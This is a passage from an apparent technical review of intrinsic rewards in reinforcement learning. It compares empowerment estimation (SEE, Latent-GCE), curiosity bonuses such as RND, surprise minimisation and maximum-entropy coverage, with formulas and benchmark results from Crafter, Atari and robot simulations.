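The usual formula for empowerment needs the probability of every outcome, which an agent in an unfamiliar world doesn't have. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this by turning the formula around. Mutual information is symmetrical, so it also equals the amount by which the outcome reduces the uncertainty about the action:

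I(A; S′ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S′, s)

They trained a neural network, the *decoder*, to look at a starting state and a final state and guess which actions led from one to the other. If q(A | S′, s) is the probability that the decoder gives to the actions the agent really took, then

I(A; S′ | s) ≥ H(A | s) + average of log₂ q(A | S′, s)

The right-hand side is a *variational lower bound*. It equals the true value when the decoder's probabilities are correct and is lower otherwise. The agent can compute it from its own experience, without a model of the world.

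Suppose the robot in the middle of its room takes one of its five actions at random. The uncertainty about the action is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. An untrained decoder that gives each action a probability of 0.2 produces a bound of zero. If it learns to give the right action a probability of 0.8, the bound rises to 2.00 bits, and at a probability of 1 it reaches 2.32. The bound rises even though the room hasn't changed, so a low estimate can mean either that a place offers little control or that the network hasn't yet learned to recognise what the agent can do there.

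A second network learns which action sequences to try, and another output learns the empowerment of each state, so after training, a single pass through the network estimates it. Computation grows linearly with the horizon, not exponentially. Mohamed and Rezende tested the method with a five-step horizon. In a world of two rooms, its estimates from small images correlated almost perfectly with exact values. Their agent also built a wall against flowing lava and ran away from a predator. In a world with a locked door, empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door.

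Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, found such bounds unstable in training and did without a decoder. Their method, Latent-GCE, learns to translate states and action sequences into lists of numbers that obey a simple rule:

outcome = G(s) × actions + noise

G(s) is a matrix that depends on the starting state. Communication engineers have an exact formula for the capacity of a channel like this:

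Empowerment(s) = max of ½ Σ log₂(1 + σᵢ pᵢ), with Σ pᵢ ≤ P

Here σᵢ measures how strongly the agent can push the outcome in direction i, and pᵢ is the part of a fixed total effort P that it puts into that direction. With a total effort of 1, a single direction of strength 3 gives 1 bit, while two directions of strength 6 give 2 bits if the agent splits its effort equally. The formula is exact for the channel the networks have learned, but the real environment may not fit such a channel well.

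Zhao and colleagues used this estimate to swing up a pendulum, including from images, and to keep a one-legged hopping robot upright with a 64-step horizon. Mohamed and Rezende's method failed to stabilise the same pendulum. These successes resemble the earlier ones with exact empowerment, because each machine again has an unstable position.

### How SEE works

Both earlier methods measure what the agent can do with a sequence of actions that it fixes in advance. Among moving zombies, a fixed sequence of twenty actions soon goes wrong. SEE uses skills instead. Each skill is a complete policy that reacts to events, and a code z selects it. In Crafter, z is a point on a sphere in 16 dimensions, so the skills form a continuous range. Potential empowerment then becomes

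E(s₀) = max over skill policies of I(Z; S₊ | S₀ = s₀)

where Z is a randomly drawn code and S₊ is the state at a random later moment. The probability of each possible delay falls by 5% per step, so the moment is 20 steps away on average and more than 60 steps away less than one time in twenty.

Ji and colleagues train two policies together. The *potential policy* looks for states with high empowerment, and the *skill policy* carries out the skills. Training repeats these steps:

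1. The potential policy plays the first 100 steps of an episode and reaches some state s₀.
2. The program draws a random code z, and the skill policy follows that one skill for up to 900 more steps.
3. The program also copies states like s₀ and runs fresh skills from the copies. From these extra runs, a classifier learns to tell which skill led from s₀ to a later state.
4. The skill policy gets a reward when the classifier can recognise the skill from its outcome.
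5. The program averages the expected reward of eight random skills from each state that the potential policy visits. This average is the empowerment estimate.
6. The potential policy gets that estimate as its own reward.

The classifier gives each skill a score:

f(s₀, s₊, z) = z · [φ(s₊) − φ(s₀)] / τ

The network φ turns a state into a point in the same 16-dimensional space as the codes, and τ is a constant, 0.1. A skill scores well if the state has moved in the direction of its code. The reward for the skill policy is

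r = f(s₀, s′, z) − λ log(average of e^f over 1,024 codes)

With λ = 1, this approximates the logarithm of q(z | s₀, s′) / p(z), which compares the skill's estimated probability after seeing the outcome with its probability beforehand. In a simpler case with four equally likely skills, if the classifier gives the right one a probability of 0.9, the reward is log₂(0.9 / 0.25) = 1.85 bits. If the classifier can only guess, it gives each skill a probability of 0.25 and the reward is zero.

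If V(s₀, z) is the average discounted reward of skill z from state s₀, then

average of V(s₀, z) over all z ≤ I(Z; S₊ | S₀ = s₀) ≤ E(s₀)

The first inequality allows for the classifier's mistakes and the second for skills the agent hasn't learned. Ji and colleagues prove that refitting the classifier and then improving the skills never lowers the mutual information if the classifier is perfect each time. They acknowledge that this doesn't hold for neural networks in practice. The agent also relies on a network to predict V, and the prediction can be too high. The estimate is therefore a lower bound in theory, but it isn't guaranteed to be one in any particular state.

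Switching from one policy to the other mid-episode makes the agent practise skills in the places the potential policy reaches. When Ji and colleagues trained the two policies in separate episodes that began from the usual starting point, the potential policy collected few achievements in Crafter.

SEE doesn't look very far ahead. The potential policy discounts the future by 5% per step, so an empowerment gain 100 steps away counts for only 0.6% as much as an immediate one. According to Hafner, a planted sapling may need many hundreds of steps before the player can harvest it, so the harvest may count for almost nothing when the sapling is planted. To learn a long chain such as wood, table, pickaxe and stone, the agent needs each stage to raise its empowerment estimate soon.

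### Seven or eight achievements out of 22

Ji and colleagues used Craftax-Classic, a faster version of Crafter in which the agent receives 1,345 numbers instead of a picture. After a billion training steps, SEE unlocked seven to eight achievements per episode. They report that the best earlier result for an intrinsic reward was about 5.5 after the same training. That result comes from the method in *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (Mohamed, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which rewards an agent for reaching states whose futures are hard to predict.

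The lead is substantial, but the two methods didn't use the same amount of simulated experience. For every step of ordinary play, SEE took another 0.9 steps in copied states to train its classifier, and these aren't included in the step count.

*Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) reports success rates in Crafter for an agent that learned to reach particular goals on request. After a billion steps, it could make a stone pickaxe in 91% of attempts but never an iron one. Iron tools are therefore difficult at this amount of training even for an agent given them as explicit goals, and a score of seven or eight means that SEE has learned much of the early game.

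The score combines both parts of the episode, so it doesn't show what an agent achieves by seeking empowerment alone. In one episode illustrated by Ji and colleagues, the potential policy collected wood, built a table and made a wooden sword in the first 100 steps. The researchers then ran several skills from that state. Across these runs, the agent slept and woke up, made a pickaxe, planted a sapling, collected stone, built a furnace and defeated an enemy. The potential policy had put the agent in a good position, but many of these later achievements came from a policy with a different reward.

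A more serious problem is that the number of achievements and the empowerment estimate don't always rise together. The λ term in the skill reward subtracts a penalty that grows with how far the state has moved in φ's space, in any direction. Without that term, a skill gets much more reward for moving further, so the agent explores more. But the reward no longer measures information, and its average over skills is no longer a lower bound on empowerment.

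Ji and colleagues therefore begin with λ = 0 and raise it gradually to 1. They also tried keeping it fixed:

| Setting of λ in Crafter | Achievements | Does the final estimate bound empowerment? |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | More than 9 | No |
| Rising from 0 to 1 | 7 to 8 | Yes, in theory |
| Always 1 | Far fewer | Yes, in theory |

Performance was best in the setting that never estimates empowerment and worst in the one closest to its definition. A version with a different classifier also had high achievement scores while its empowerment estimate collapsed. In the published schedule, λ stays at 0 for the first 600 million steps of a two-billion-step run and reaches 1 only at 1.6 billion. At one billion steps it is 0.4, so even the seven to eight achievements at that point come from an agent whose skills still had a strong incentive to explore.

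The achievements are therefore evidence for the combination of empowerment with an exploration bonus. The empowerment estimate still had some use, since it rose during training and the potential policy gathered materials by following it. The poor result with λ always at 1 fits the earlier point that empowerment alone gives no direct incentive to explore.

### Which variables count as control

The classifier in Crafter receives only the agent's inventory, as 12 numbers covering the game's six materials and six kinds of tool. The two policies receive everything else as well, but a skill can earn a reward only if its outcome is recognisable from the inventory. Ji and colleagues restricted the classifier's input because an agent that controlled its exact health, hunger and thirst would also count as empowered, and so might learn a skill for losing health.

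The choice is reasonable, but it explains much of the resource gathering. The agent has to change its inventory to make its skills recognisable, which it can do only by collecting, crafting or using things. The objective still doesn't reward a large stock in itself. Wood raises empowerment because the agent can keep it or turn it into a pickaxe or a sword, each of which leaves a different inventory. The agent in the 2014 block world, where only position counted, had no such reason to gather resources.

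The shelter is harder to interpret. Ji and colleagues describe a "house" of plants and crafting tables that the agent built at night early in training, and interpret it as a defence against enemies. But planting a sapling or building a table also changes the inventory by using up items. An agent could therefore surround itself with these objects because placing them makes a skill recognisable, and be protected by accident. Comparing how often the agent builds when the game has zombies and when it doesn't would help to separate the two explanations.

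Ji and colleagues also list house building among the skills the agent carries out after reaching an empowered state. This makes house building a use of the agent's existing options rather than a way for the potential policy to gain more. If "early in training" means the first 600 million steps, the skills were also still being trained on the reward that doesn't measure information.

Each of the main behaviour examples comes from a single training run. For building, Ji and colleagues add a picture from each of the other four runs, but they chose which episodes to use. The pictures show that all five agents sometimes placed objects around themselves, though not how often they did this or whether it kept the zombies out.

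The agent also learned to survive by avoiding and killing zombies and skeletons. The explanation, as in the block world, is that death ends all control. However, most rewards that are positive at every step also give an agent a reason to live longer, so Ji and colleagues trained a second agent with a reward of 1 for each step it stayed alive. It learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting. They report this without figures, but it suggests that crafting isn't just a side effect of staying alive. The comparison can't show that empowerment in general leads to crafting, because only the empowerment agent had a reward that depended on its inventory.

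### An ant, a ball and three blocks

A cleaner test of the choice of variables uses a simulated four-legged robot, the ant, in a walled arena with a ball. Ji and colleagues trained it once with empowerment over all 42 variables of its state and once with empowerment over only the ball's two coordinates. With all 42 variables, the potential policy moved the ant to the middle of the arena and kept it there, and the skills then moved it in different directions. With only the ball's coordinates, the potential policy moved the ant to the ball, and the skills made it kick or dribble the ball to different places. The starting positions also differed, but the change of destination follows directly from the choice of variables that counted as the outcome.

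In a third task, a robot gripper started far from three blocks in the corner of a play area, and only the blocks' positions counted. The potential policy moved the gripper behind the blocks and kept it there, and the skills knocked them in different directions. Klyubin and colleagues had found the same pattern next to a movable box by exact calculation, but here the machine first had to learn to move.

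The two older methods did worse in all three tasks. With empowerment over the whole state, both barely moved the ant, and neither got it to the middle. Latent-GCE sometimes reached the ball but kicked it into a corner, where the ant should have less control over it. The comparison has some weaknesses. Ji and colleagues had to write much of the code for both methods themselves, because no complete versions were public. Mohamed and Rezende's method was unstable, so they gave it a horizon of only 30 steps, compared with 100 for Latent-GCE. When they checked their versions on two simple tasks, a pendulum and a ball in a box, Latent-GCE found the most empowered states in both tasks, but Mohamed and Rezende's method found them in neither. Zhao and colleagues had reported that both methods succeed with the ball, so Ji and colleagues' version of Mohamed and Rezende's method may have been weaker than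 the one Zhao and colleagues tested. Neither method was part of the Crafter comparison.

In these tasks, a high empowerment estimate can also be almost meaningless. A robot's joints can take any angle, so a sensitive classifier can tell skills apart by tiny differences in posture. Ji and colleagues showed in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that this can raise empowerment without limit. To limit this effect, SEE adds random noise to the classifier's input states in these tasks, which hides very small movements. It also uses the simple score f, which makes it harder to separate skills by fine detail.

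The second precaution made a large difference. When Ji and colleagues replaced the score with a more flexible network, the estimate for the ant rose but the ant behaved worse. In the ball task, the ball visited 280 of the arena's 576 squares during training, compared with 539 under standard SEE, and the skills hardly moved it. They therefore also measured distances to the centre, the ball and the blocks instead of relying on the estimate. These measures are useful, but they show how much the researchers' expectations about sensible behaviour shaped the method.

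### Using empowerment to prepare for later tasks

Ji and colleagues didn't test whether the Crafter agent could learn a new task faster after its training, but two other experiments tested this kind of reuse in simpler worlds.

Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, used a grid world small enough for exact calculation. They first trained agents to seek empowerment and then gave them a goal somewhere in the grid. To avoid having to choose a horizon, they added up empowerment over many horizons, with less weight on the longer ones:

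E₁(s) + 0.95 E₂(s) + 0.95² E₃(s) + …

Eₙ is n-step empowerment. This avoids the flat scores of a very long horizon. In the robot's empty room, it would also give the robot a reason to keep moving toward the middle after two-step empowerment became flat.

The benefit of this preparation depended on the learning algorithm. With REINFORCE, one of the simplest methods, prepared agents learned new goals with less experience than agents that started from scratch. The advantage was smaller with an actor-critic method, which also learns a value function. With DQN, which learns the value of each action, prepared agents learned faster and ended up with better results. The preparation did not clearly help PPO, a more advanced actor-critic method, but did not harm it either. Schneider and colleagues suggest that empowerment makes learning more stable, which would help less when an algorithm is already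 stable.

They also compared a policy that prepared by going to states with high empowerment with one that prepared by choosing actions that made full use of the options at each state. Both beat starting from scratch, and going to high-empowerment states worked best. This supports the distinction between potential and effective empowerment that SEE relies on, although a central position helps most in a world like this grid, with goals in every possible place.

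In *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026) estimated empowerment for simulated robots using only recordings of earlier behaviour, and kept the estimate fixed while agents learned to reach goals. The estimate was high at corridor junctions in a maze and near a ball that the robot could kick, and low at the entrances to teleporters that sent the agent to a random exit. It fell when a robot arm lifted a block, because the gripper had to stay closed to hold it.

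An agent rewarded simply with such an estimate may stop at the first good place it finds, as the ant did in the middle of its arena. Garg and colleagues therefore based the reward on the highest empowerment the agent reached at any point in the episode, so that it lost no reward by moving on. They also reduced this bonus to zero halfway through training. The bonus improved learning in five of nine combinations of task and recorded data and made little difference in the others.

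Even when empowerment helps, the state with more of it isn't always the better starting point. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues compare two states. From the first, an agent can reliably reach either of two places. From the second, it can aim for any of three but sometimes ends up in the wrong one. The first state has more empowerment, but the second is better on average if the agent will learn only later which places are valuable.

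### The cost of training and the cost of acting

Once SEE is trained, choosing an action takes little compute. The agent passes its observation through a moderately sized network, which gives a value for each of the 17 actions, and takes the action with the highest value. It doesn't simulate future steps, and it can choose actions this way on maps it has never seen.

Each full training run of SEE in Crafter took two billion steps of ordinary play and another 1.8 billion in copied states. The block-world agent needed no training but simulated up to 180,000 steps for every decision. At that upper limit, 3.8 billion steps would cover about 21,000 decisions, or 21 episodes of 1,000 turns. On this rough count, which leaves out network updates, learning takes less computation only if the agent acts for longer than that. The two worlds also differ too much in difficulty for an exact comparison.

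In Crafter, SEE also requires copied states. A computer game can easily save a situation and run it again with another skill, but nobody can do that with a physical robot. SEE learned from ordinary episodes in the ant, ball and block tasks, but the empowerment estimate collapsed in the version that did so in Crafter.

Reusing an empowerment estimate can reduce the training needed per task. Garg and colleagues trained each estimate with a million updates on recorded data, then used it for all the goals in that world. Somebody still had to collect the data, and the estimate applies only to the world it came from. Schneider and colleagues compared their grid-world agent with agents that start from scratch, but they counted training only from when the goal appeared, which leaves out the empowerment training. For a single goal, that extra training might exceed the training it saves, but it is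 more likely to reduce the total when an agent has to learn many goals in the same world.

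## Curiosity agents in video games

SEE got its best results in Crafter with a setting that encouraged exploration and never estimated empowerment, so novelty alone may produce some of the same behaviour. Curiosity agents test this more cleanly, because their reward depends only on how unfamiliar or unpredictable their experience is, not on what they could do next.

### Three ways to reward novelty

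The simplest bonus is based on visit counts. Besides β/√N(s), researchers use β/N(s), which falls faster, so the hundredth visit earns a hundredth of the first bonus instead of a tenth. Counting takes little computation, but it is useless when states rarely repeat. A greyscale game screen of 84 by 84 pixels can show so many images that nearly every count would stay at 1, and every screen would seem equally new. *Pseudo-counts* partly solve this by using a model of how likely each screen is, so that a screen counts as partly familiar if it resembles earlier ones.

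*Prediction-error curiosity* rewards the agent when it fails to foresee the result of its own action. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used this version:

r = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²

Here xₜ is the current screen and aₜ the action. The network φ turns a screen into a shorter list of numbers, its *features*, and the forward model f predicts the features of the next screen. The reward is the squared distance between the predicted and actual features. Each step takes one pass through each network, plus the training of f.

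The choice of φ matters. Predicting raw pixels worked badly, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the error. One alternative trains φ to predict which action the agent took from two successive screens, so the features pick out what the agent can immediately affect. Mohamed and Rezende's decoder makes the same kind of prediction, but theirs determines the reward, while this one only shapes the features. The other alternative gives φ random weights and never trains it. This worked surprisingly well, perhaps because Atari screens are visually simple.

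Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, went further and dropped the prediction of the next screen. Random network distillation (RND) uses a fixed random network g and trains a second network ĝ to copy its output on the screens the agent has seen:

r = ‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖²

The output of g has no meaning in itself, but ĝ copies it well on screens like those it has trained on and badly on others, so the error indicates how unfamiliar a screen is. The researchers tested this with handwritten digits by training ĝ mostly on zeros, plus varying numbers of examples of another digit. The more examples of that digit they included, the smaller the error on new images of it. In a game, computing the bonus requires only a forward pass on each batch of experience, without simulating the future.

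None of these bonuses accounts for novelty more than one step ahead, so the agent relies on a learned value function to reach distant novelty. With a discount factor of 0.99, an unfamiliar room 100 steps away counts 37% as much as one next door. Learning such values takes a lot of experience, and most of the RND experiments used 1.97 billion frames of play.

### Fifty-four environments

The large-scale study covered 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a juggling task, a four-legged robot, two-player Pong, and a three-dimensional maze with and without a television. Outside the mazes, the main experiments gave the agent no game reward, and Burda and colleagues used the score only to measure what it had learned. They also withheld the signal that an episode had ended, because an agent that receives it can do well in some games just by staying alive, which would have made it hard to tell what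 curiosity contributed.

Scores rose in most of the Atari games anyway. The agent beat random play in 75% of them with features trained to identify actions, and in 70% with random features. The appendix gives 71% and 67% for games in which the agent was ahead during most of its training. Random play is a weak baseline, though, and the curious agent scored below it in a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey.

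Breakout shows why curiosity can raise a score. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The longer the ball stays in play, the more complicated and harder to predict the pattern of remaining bricks becomes. When the agent runs out of lives, the game restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. Dying therefore means less novelty, so the agent learns to stay alive and hit bricks even though it isn't directly rewarded for either.

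This explanation depends on what happens after death. Each Crafter episode starts on a new map, so an agent that treated death there as just another step might find it a quick way to reach new terrain. The curiosity agent survives in Breakout because of how the game restarts, whereas an empowerment agent avoids death because it would lose control.

Agents also learned recognisable skills in the other environments. The robot developed a walking motion, and the juggling agent learned to intercept and strike the balls. In Super Mario Bros., an agent that learned from 2,048 parallel copies of the game instead of 128 reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew so long that the game emulator malfunctioned. Rallies also lengthened in the ordinary one-player version while the score levelled off, because the agent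 had learned to control the ball but had no incentive to win points.

One experiment used a maze of nine rooms to test whether curiosity could help an agent reach a distant goal. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and got a reward only on arrival. Without curiosity it never found the goal, so it had no reward to learn from. With a curiosity bonus it usually learned to reach the goal every time.

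Burda and colleagues suggest that these results are partly due to game designers, who arrange their games so that a player who makes progress keeps seeing new things. If so, the agents benefited from planning that people did when they built the levels.

### Keys and skulls in Montezuma's Revenge

The first level of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge is an underground maze of 24 rooms, and the player needs keys to open some of the doors. Rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. Agents trained with the RND bonus and no game reward consistently found more than half the rooms, and one run found 21. They picked up keys because keys gave access to new rooms.

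Burda and colleagues then combined the bonus with the game's own reward and compared average scores in six games that are hard to explore:

| Game | Game reward only | With prediction error | With RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
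| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

The best previous score in Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state was 3,700 points. The strongest agents trained with random network distillation (RND) often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level. RND's exploration bonus made little or no difference in Gravitar, Solaris and Pitfall!, so it is far from a general solution to exploration.

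RND does not reliably finish the level, which has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each key works only once. The last room is behind two doors, so the agent has to save two keys by leaving easier doors shut. Saving a key preserves the option of opening a later door, but RND rewards the agent for what it sees next, and opening the nearest door brings both points and new scenery. Burda and colleagues conclude that their method handles the consequences of short-term decisions but not decisions that the agent must coordinate over a long time.

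The agent also took risks that an empowerment agent would avoid. Once it had collected every reward it could reach reliably, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. It probably did this because dangerous moments are hard to reach and survive, so they stay rare in its experience and remain novel. The researchers also counted future novelty rewards beyond the end of each game, since cutting them off there would have made the agent too cautious. Agents trained this way explored more rooms.

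### What the noisy television rewards

Curiosity leads to control only where the agent needs control to reach new states. Part of the reason is visible in the formula for prediction error. Suppose the forward model gives each next state a probability q, and the reward is the surprise, −log₂ q. From state s, the average reward is then

H(S′ | A, s) + D

The first term is the noise that the formula for empowerment subtracts. D is the extra surprise caused by the model's own ignorance, and it shrinks to zero as the model learns. A prediction-error agent that has finished learning therefore gets its reward from exactly the part of the outcome that it can't control. The lamps in the robot's room show the contrast:

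| Lamp | Surprise after learning | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Flickers at random, whatever the robot does | 1 bit per step | 0 bits |
| Comes on half the time when the robot presses a button | 1 bit per press | 0.32 bits |
| Obeys a dependable switch | 0 bits | 1 bit |

Control can therefore only come from D, while the agent is still learning. In Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to play skilfully to reach the states its model predicts poorly, and if it plays badly it soon returns to familiar screens.

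Burda and colleagues put a television in their maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. The agent could then get surprises without going anywhere, and it learned to reach the goal much more slowly, though in some runs it eventually reached the goal consistently.

The same problem also arose unintentionally in Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers set the game to randomly repeat the agent's previous action, a standard way to stop agents from memorising a sequence of moves, so an agent at the edge of a room couldn't predict whether it would cross into the next one. The agent with the prediction-error bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, which explains its score of 400.

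Visit counts work for a coin or a television with a few channels, because each picture soon becomes familiar. They fail if the screen shows fresh static, since every picture then has a count of 1. RND avoids the fault of prediction error, because the current picture fully determines the output of g. But each fresh picture of static is one that ĝ was never trained on, so the bonus falls only as ĝ learns to match g on static in general. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) lists RND among the methods that need a lot of data before they can filter out noise.

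A more direct remedy is to reward improvement in prediction. If a lamp flickers at random and the model predicts 0.5 every time, its squared error is 0.25 before and after each lesson, so there is no improvement to reward. Schmidhuber proposed this in 1991, but one observation gives a very unreliable estimate of progress. Hou and colleagues therefore train a second network to predict how large the model's error would have been before its latest update:

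r = expected earlier error − current error

They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this reward is zero exactly when the model has learned nothing. In their tests with added noise, the agent explored more of a three-dimensional maze and scored higher in Atari games than agents that used earlier exploration bonuses.

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) instead subtracts an estimate of the error that will remain once the model has learned all it can. For the flickering lamp that error is 0.25, so the reward falls to zero. The estimate is useful early on because it is easier to learn how unpredictable something is than to learn what will happen. In a small grid world with both predictable and random events, this agent learned a more accurate model than agents rewarded for prediction error, rare visits or RND.

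These methods remove the reward for noise, but they still don't reward control. For example, an agent could spend a long time watching a lighthouse that flashes in a long, regular pattern. Its model would improve as it learned the pattern, but it would gain no new abilities because it can't influence the light.

### Curiosity in 2025 and 2026

RND remains a standard baseline. *TABX* (2026), which introduces a simulator for battles between teams of agents, uses it as the representative exploration method, and *Information-Based Exploration via Random Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares it with a new bonus in mazes and miniature Atari games. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) attributes RND's success to combining a local novelty signal with a value function that predicts future novelty. The paper's own method keeps this structure but uses many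 random networks instead of one, and adds measures that keep the networks able to learn as the novelty signal changes.

Mohamed and colleagues, whose method held the earlier record for an intrinsic reward in Crafter, changed what the agent has to predict. Their reward is

r = ‖φ(s, a) − ψ(s₊)‖

where φ represents the current state and action, and ψ represents a state s₊ from later in the same episode. Training pulls the two representations together when s₊ really did follow from s and a, and pushes them apart for mismatched pairs. The agent then earns more when its later states are hard to match with what it is doing now.

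If the networks were perfect, an agent that maximised this reward would minimise the mutual information between its current state and action and its future state. That quantity splits into two parts:

I(S, A; S₊) = I(S; S₊) + I(A; S₊ | S)

The second part is the information that actions carry into the future, which an empowerment agent tries to increase. In theory, the method should therefore reduce control, but it produced some of the most skilful behaviour of any curiosity agent. A simulated humanoid in a U-shaped maze learned to jump over the wall, which none of the competing agents did.

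The networks' errors help explain this. They match pairs badly in unfamiliar situations, so the reward also works as a novelty bonus, and a humanoid needs skilled movement to get anywhere unfamiliar. Mohamed and colleagues found that exploration became much worse when they replaced the two representations with a single network that scored each pair directly.

The method visited more distinct states than RND and prediction-error curiosity in two mazes and a task with a robot arm, and it unlocked more achievements than either in Crafter. Compared with a recent method that rewards distance in time from earlier states, it did about as well with a four-legged robot, better with the humanoid, worse with the arm and much better in Crafter. It also explored all of a large grid that contained a patch of random colours. The networks learn to ignore noise that changes at every step because it doesn't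 help to match a present state with its future.

The agent's horizon in Crafter was short. Its reward weighted each future step at only 30% of the step before, so the reward depended almost entirely on the next two or three states. A learned value function again spread the reward over longer stretches. Training took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor. The agent did not estimate its own options, yet its score was not far below SEE's.

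### Rewarding the familiar instead

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, reversed the objective. Their surprise-minimising agent gets a higher reward for states that resemble what it has already experienced in the current episode:

r = log p(s)

Here p is a running estimate of how likely each state is, based on the episode so far. In the simplest version, the agent only updates an average and a spread for each variable, which takes very little computation. The policy also receives these figures as input, so the agent can learn that an unfamiliar place will become familiar if it stays there.

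Berseth and colleagues chose worlds that become disordered on their own, because in a quiet world this agent could simply stand still. In Tetris, new pieces keep falling whatever the player does. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, enemies throw fireballs. A simulated humanoid slides toward a cliff, stands on a treadmill that carries it backward, or balances on a pedestal while random forces and thrown objects hit it.

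The agent learned to play Tetris almost perfectly and stopped losing games, as did an agent trained directly to avoid losing. A full board is unusual and unstable, so clearing rows keeps the board familiar. In Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. The humanoid braced itself at the edge of the cliff, jumped forward to stay on the treadmill longer, and kept its place on the pedestal.

Agents with RND or prediction-error bonuses got worse at Tetris and Doom as they trained. In Tetris they built ever more varied piles of blocks instead of clearing them. Novelty-seeking humanoids jumped off cliffs and pedestals and rolled around on treadmills, falling in many different ways.

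Berseth and colleagues measured how much each kind of agent changed the variety of states compared with random play, to show how the games differ. In Tetris, RND raised their entropy measure by only 1.5, while surprise minimisation lowered it by 11.9. In the Atari game Berzerk, RND raised it by 17.2 and surprise minimisation lowered it by 2.9. Random play in Tetris already produces about as much variety as novelty-seeking does, so only an agent that minimises surprise has to learn anything there, whereas finding variety in Berzerk takes more skill.

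The two objectives are only partly opposed, because they measure familiarity over different periods. RND compares a state with everything the agent has seen in training, while the surprise-minimising agent compares it only with the current episode. In a haunted-house game, enemies chase the agent until it finds its way through randomly placed doors to a safe room. With surprise minimisation alone, the agent didn't explore enough to find the room. With an added visit-count bonus, it learned to search for the doors, accepting more surprise at first in return for less later. The bonus also improved walking on the treadmill but made no difference on the cliff or the pedestal, where the agent already did well.

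Others have added a preference for the familiar to an ordinary task. In *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021), a small surprise-minimising reward made energy use steadier in a simulation where the agent set energy prices. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) turns the RND error into a penalty for language models, to discourage unusual answers that the scoring system scores too highly.

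Seeking novelty and seeking familiarity can both lead an agent to control its surroundings, which suggests that control is a by-product of each objective. An agent learns control when its reward requires something that wouldn't happen by itself. Unskilled play in Breakout keeps leading back to the same wall of bricks, so an agent that seeks novelty has to learn to hit the ball. In Tetris, unskilled play leaves a messy pile of blocks, which an agent that prefers the familiar has to learn to clear. The choice of environment matters as much as the objective here, since each research group mainly tested its agents in environments that suited them.

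Survival or skilful play is therefore weak evidence that an agent values having options. Putting the agent in a different environment would be a better test. In an empty, quiet room, a surprise-minimising robot could stay in the corner where it started, a novelty-seeker would visit each cell until none was new, and an empowerment agent would move away from the walls and stay away from them.

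## Agents that spread over as many states as they can

A novelty bonus fades once the agent has seen everything. A coverage objective doesn't, because it rewards the agent for continuing to spread out. Researchers have defined spreading out in three ways that are easy to confuse. Maximum-entropy exploration makes the agent's visits to different states as even as possible. Causal entropic forces push a system toward positions from which its future could unfold in many different ways. The maximum occupancy principle rewards an agent for varied behaviour over its whole future. They also need different things from a computer:

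| Objective | What it makes varied | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy exploration | The share of time spent in each state | A record of visits, and usually a planner that can reach the rare states |
| Causal entropic forces | Possible futures up to a fixed time | Many simulated futures at every moment |
| Maximum occupancy | Future actions, and sometimes their results | A value function |

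### Making visits even

In *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018) looked for the policy with the highest visit entropy H(d), the measure of coverage used in the robot's room example. They gave less weight to later visits.

No state has a fixed reward under this objective. Going to a cell helps only if the agent rarely goes there, which depends on the rest of its behaviour. Averaging two good policies doesn't work either, since the blend can spread the agent's time less evenly than the two policies did. Hazan and colleagues therefore build up a collection of policies:

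1. Estimate how often the current collection visits each state.
2. Give each state a reward that rises as its visits get rarer, roughly −log₂ d(s). A state that takes up half the time is worth 1 bit, and one that takes up a thousandth is worth about 10.
3. Use any standard planning or learning method to find a policy that does well on this reward.
4. Add that policy to the collection with a small weight, and repeat.

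At the start of a run, the agent draws one policy from the collection and follows it throughout. The method provably gets as close to the maximum as the user wants, but the proof's bound on the number of repetitions is loose. For the 100 cells of the robot's room, the bound is about 25 million repetitions to come within 0.14 bits, and each repetition has its own planning problem. Actual runs may need far fewer. *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts* (Kulkarni, 2026) avoids repeated trial runs by calculating the policy from the eigenvectors of a matrix. In grid worlds without noise, this method explored about as well as methods that use trial runs.

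High coverage doesn't always take skill, though. If the robot in its room chooses among its five moves uniformly at random, it is as likely to move from any cell to a neighbour as from that neighbour back. In the long run it spends equal time in all 100 cells and so reaches the maximum of 6.64 bits without learning anything. The robot needs skill to maximise coverage only where some states are harder to reach than to leave, such as an upper floor from which one wrong move drops it back to the ground.

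### Keeping many futures open

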